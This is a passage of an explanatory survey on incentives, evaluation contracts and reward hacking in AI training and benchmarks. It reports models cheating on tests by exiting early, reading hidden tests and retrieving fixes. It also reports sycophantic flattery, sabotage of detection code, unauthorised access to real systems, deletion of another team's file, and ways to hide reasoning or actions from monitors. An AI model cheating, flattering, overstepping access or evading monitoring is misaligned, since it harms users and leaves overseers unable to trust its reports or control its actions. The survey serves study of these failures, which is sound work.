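They also used conversations that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. Among contracts in which pay never fell as the score rose, the best one for keeping the largest possible payment low had three levels: nothing for the lowest scores, a basic payment for the middle ones and a bonus for the highest.

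No company was offered these contracts. The calculations assume that a company would choose the most profitable of three known models, each with a fixed distribution of scores. A real company might instead train its cheap model to please the evaluator, which is the kind of unknown action that Carroll's principal guards against.

### Inspecting only some of the answers

Holmstrom's result that any informative signal is worth using assumes that the signal is free, but careful evaluation of an answer can cost more than the answer did. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, let a cheap signal determine when to pay for a better one. The agent is again the provider:

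1. The customer announces which results of the cheap check will lead to an inspection, and what she will pay in each case.
2. The provider chooses a model and delivers the work.
3. The customer sees the result of the cheap check.
4. She either pays at once or pays for an inspection, and then pays the provider according to what it finds.

The question-answering example uses data from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts, and three OpenAI models, of which GPT-4o is the most expensive. The cheap check is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. The inspection is a human comparison with an answer by GPT-4 Turbo. The calculation assumes that an answer the evaluator prefers is worth $2 to the customer. Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for those that win the comparison. This makes GPT-4o the provider's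 most profitable choice and leaves the customer with an average of $1.00, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt.

Length is useful here because GPT-4o mini, the cheapest model, tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o. But the calculation treats each model's typical length as fixed. A provider could tell the cheap model to be brief so that more of its answers could earn the $0.47, and the customer might then need a different contract.

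The coding example uses the success rates of six OpenAI models on 500 bug reports from SWE-bench. The cheap check consists of two tests, the inspection consists of eight more, and the customer always wants GPT-5. When inspection is cheap, the best contract requires it after both initial tests succeed. When inspection costs more, the best contract requires it after both fail, and when it is very expensive, the best contract never requires it.

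The change makes sense because a good model rarely fails both tests. If it passes each test 70% of the time, it passes both in 49% of cases and fails both in 9%, so the customer pays for far fewer inspections. This example simulates test results from average success rates and assumes they are independent, but real tests of the same software often fail together.

Random inspection looks even cheaper. The customer could inspect one answer in ten and pay a $5 bonus for good work, or inspect one in a hundred and pay $50. The provider's expected bonus is the same, but the customer spends a tenth as much on inspection. In theory she can keep inspecting less often and raising the bonus until inspection costs almost nothing, but the bonus would become too large to pay. Saig and colleagues therefore study two more realistic cases, one in which the customer can't commit in advance to a probability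 of inspection and one in which an inspection can only reduce the payment.

### Careless labels from human annotators

Hidden effort can also damage a proxy before any model trains on it, because reward models learn from annotators whose care the developer can't observe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator compares two responses carefully with probability η and otherwise chooses at random. Checking the labels against an expert's is inefficient because careful people often disagree. If a fully careful annotator would agree with the expert 60% of the time, one who is careful 80% of the time would agree 58% of the time. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test needed about 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell good work from bad. Liu and colleagues propose giving annotators some of the same comparisons twice. If a fully careful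 annotator repeats 95% of her choices, one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86%, a much easier difference to detect. The developer can then tie a bonus to this rate. In their model, as the number of repeated comparisons grows, pay that rises steadily with the rate approaches the ideal result faster than a single bonus for passing a threshold. The method works only if careless choices are random. An annotator who always picks the longer response would be perfectly consistent, and the reward model would learn to favour length.

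### Language models that choose whether to check

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses language models as the agents. Two of them play a text game in which each must choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other player can find out which, by paying for a check and giving up a small task of its own. It can then post a warning.

One experiment fixed the partner's behaviour so that the pair succeeded if and only if the model checked. The model's own task was worth 0.35, success was worth 1 to the pair, and the model received a share α of that. With k as the price of the check, its private gain from checking was

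α − 0.35 − k

With a price of 0.10, the model gains from checking only if its share is above 0.45. At a share of 0.40, it loses 0.05 by checking, although the pair gains 0.55 overall.

Malenfant recorded 3,015 decisions per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the formula closely across nine prices. It never checked when checking would lose it 0.05, checked 68.9% of the time when it would break even, and always checked when it would gain 0.05. Other models checked even when doing so lowered their own payoff. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46.3% of such decisions and Fable 5 in 97.9%. Both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so faulty arithmetic doesn't explain this.

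These choices depended heavily on the setting. When both players acted freely, Fable 5 checked only 55.6% of the time even when the price of checking was zero, and 5.6% when it was 0.15, so its behaviour in the controlled experiment is a poor guide to how it would act in a real team. The models were also responding to payoffs described in a prompt, rather than being trained with rewards that changed their parameters.

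In another experiment, which is closer to reward training, an optimiser repeatedly rewrote the models' instructions to raise the game score, which included team success. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value, and the new instructions told the model to avoid it. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success with the new instructions fell to 12.5%, compared with 89.1% with the original instructions. When he reversed the pattern, success with the new instructions fell to zero, compared with 100% with the original ones.

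Three separate runs for Claude Opus 4.8 all reached 100%, so the score did not show which instructions depended on the pattern. One set of instructions made the model check every time, and the model still succeeded when the pattern changed. The other two sets almost never led to a check, and they failed the same way Muse Spark's did.

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, rewards a check for its effect. It creates versions of the game that look identical but have different unsafe options, then replays each with and without the check. A check earns credit only if it improves the result in every version, after subtracting the penalty for checking. With instructions optimised this way, all five tested models kept checking when the pattern changed, although the smaller ones often failed to use the warnings. To apply the method elsewhere, a developer would need to know which hidden facts matter and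 be able to vary them without changing what the model can see.

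## Evidence from production training and deployed systems

Malenfant's optimiser rewrote the prompts of models that were already trained. When a developer changes the reward of a model that the public uses, outsiders usually learn the details only if the developer explains them, which tends to happen after a failure.

### A user-approval signal in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company believes caused this.

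OpenAI trains these updates with several reward signals. It chooses them by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the thumbs signal probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

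OpenAI didn't disclose the weights, so this example uses invented numbers to illustrate how a useful signal might reverse a ranking. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If approval has 20% of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.64 to 0.56. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58. The ranking reverses once approval has more than a third of the weight, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the primary signal.

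Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

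The A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had just become a reward. A model that learns to win approval through flattery will do well on both the reward and the test. The testers' impressions depended less on the reward, but OpenAI gave them less weight because they were subjective.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days after completing the release, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B results look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That weighting might correct for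 answers that users come to regret, but not for pleasant falsehoods that they never discover.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish results from a training run without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from that signal and how much from memory or the new data.

### What spread from reward hacking at Anthropic

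MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, ran a more controlled study at Anthropic. They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through further training on invented documents or through its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they chose because a model could cheat in them. One trick was to make the program exit with a success code before any test could fail.

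The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways the reward had never encouraged. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

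Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, and safety training on more varied prompts reduced it. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, left the faulty reward unchanged but told the model during training that exploiting the scorer was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think that a model trained to cheat against its instructions learns to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permitting the cheating breaks this association.

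The study compares training runs that differ in a known way, so it gives much better evidence about causes than OpenAI's account of GPT-4o does. But the researchers chose environments where cheating was possible and supplied the tricks for it, so the rates they found don't apply to ordinary production training.

### How often coding tests are wrong

A model has more incentive to cheat when tests reject honest solutions. In 2026, OpenAI audited the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. These benchmarks measure finished models rather than provide training rewards, but they take their tasks and tests from the history of real software projects, as the Qwen Team does for training, so training tasks may well contain similar faults.

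In 2024, OpenAI picked the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a further review of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

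In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but any solution without a function called get_annotation failed, even though the description never mentioned that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the description. For example, one set of tests covered three bugs in a mathematical function, while the description covered only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

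OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the later audit of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five engineers also separately reviewed each flagged task.

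| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Reason for review | o3 did not solve them consistently | Automated filter flagged them |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 by agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the full set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The shares of the full sets count only the faults the audits found, so the true shares could be higher. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% for SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

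The selection also affects which faults appear in the Verified audit. It left out the problems that o3 solved, where most tests that accept wrong code would be. METR's study is better evidence on that kind of error. It found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches. The Pro audit did look for tests that let incomplete work pass. Engineers identified this as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agent-led review did so in only 4.1%. A developer who uses AI agents to check training tasks may therefore miss many of these faults, which did the most lasting damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

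A test that rejects honest solutions can also reinforce cheating. Suppose a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, and one of sixteen attempts passes because it found and read the hidden test. In GRPO, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. If no attempt cheats, all sixteen score zero and the policy learns nothing. The task reinforces honest work only if an honest attempt happens to guess the name.

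Remembering relevant information can help a model pass a test just as reading the test would. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

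The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix, rather than working it out, in 63% of its successful attempts on the benchmark. When Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

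Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points. If sealing the histories affected only the tasks with retrieved fixes, the model could still solve about three-quarters of them. It had the ability but took the easier route, so a retrieved answer is evidence of low effort but not necessarily of low ability. Some of the later solutions may have come from memory, which Cursor's restrictions couldn't remove.

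### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, the same uncertainty prevented METR (2026) from reliably measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same software for running agents.

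| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. A training reward that failed to detect the cheating would have credited all the attempts that used it.

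The lowest figure comes from METR's standard method, which may underestimate the model's ability. The method assumes that the model could not have honestly completed any task on which it cheated, and Cursor's test of another model suggests that this is often wrong. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids this assumption but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. Instead of relying on these figures, METR used the general trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

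### Rates of cheating across models

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for models from several developers. The benchmark, part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table takes its figure for Gemini 4 Neon from the tracker and the others from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

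| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Low rates are possible on these tasks, and two models from one company can differ greatly. Readers can't infer the cause from the figures, because the models differ in much more than their rewards. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control, though it also does private evaluations for AI companies. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

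Descriptions of individual exploits are often more useful than exploit rates for repairing a scorer. *Reward Hacking*, a web page on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes two exploits. When asked to speed up some training code, the model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained the forecasting model on it. A developer could prevent the first exploit by timing the whole program and the second by storing the test data where Claude can't reach it.

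### Practices that developers describe

Developers can often see a model planning a shortcut in its written reasoning, but penalising that reasoning risks training the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Suppose honest attempts pass 40% of the time, shortcuts always pass, and a monitor subtracts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt would then earn 0.4 on average, an admitted shortcut 0.2, and an unmentioned shortcut 1.

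METR lists not training against the model's reasoning as one of OpenAI's safety practices, and says this reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. The developer therefore gives up a training signal. Holmstrom's theory favours using any informative signal that costs nothing, but the reasoning stays informative only if the model has no incentive to change what it writes. The developer can still use shortcuts the model admits to in its reasoning to find and repair faulty tasks.

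In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now checks, during training and again before release, how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI adopted stricter rules after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that these rules slow its releases.

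Keeping reasoning out of the reward is also hard to do reliably. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after that. In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, but did not regard them as a significant safety concern. An outsider who knew only the intended practice would have been wrong about how these models were rewarded.

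Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a setup mistake in an outside evaluation left the models connected to the internet. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The company has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward such behaviour, and has added a test in which a misconfigured security exercise has no legitimate solution. It also finds that reward hacking is harder to reduce as models advance.

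Developers can also teach a model what to do when it can't complete a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) says the company trained GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task is impossibly large or poorly specified. OpenAI described the training as imperfect. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of impossible coding tasks, it still exploited the tests 76% of the time. This doesn't prove that the training failed, since the rate might have been higher without it, and contradictory tests differ from an oversized task.

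Tests before release can also miss problems that appear only over long periods of work. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who used a long-running model saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring the whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access. The monitoring shows more of the model's effort, but OpenAI introduced it together with further alignment training, so their effects are hard to separate.

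### Comparison runs, disclosure and definitions

Developers may have better evidence than they publish. OpenAI says in its account of GPT-4o that it often tests minor training changes independently before combining them in one update. Results from those tests, and from a run that left out only the thumbs signal, would help show which change, or combination of changes, caused the flattery. Without such results, outsiders can compare the old and new models but can't attribute the difference to a particular reward.

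Outside evaluators see more, but the developer still has some control over what they publish. METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post about it. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and that its conclusions did not change. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

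Evaluators with closer access also faced tighter limits on what they could disclose. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI. They found flaws including an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

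Under terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work against their developers. This may produce direct evidence about rewards, and Apollo plans a public report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

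Even full disclosure wouldn't make the published rates comparable, because evaluators count different things. METR counts cases where an agent improves its test result by exploiting bugs or breaking the task's rules. Gray Swan also counts cases where an agent reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. A monitor built to detect copied fixes would not flag this deletion.

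A rate also doesn't show why a model behaved well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a game-playing system that earned its reward by collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the system learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. A model may avoid shortcuts because it follows the user's wishes or because it has learned that evaluators penalise the ones they detect. METR found the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because it was fairly overt. METR might worry more if future models misbehave much less in tests, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.
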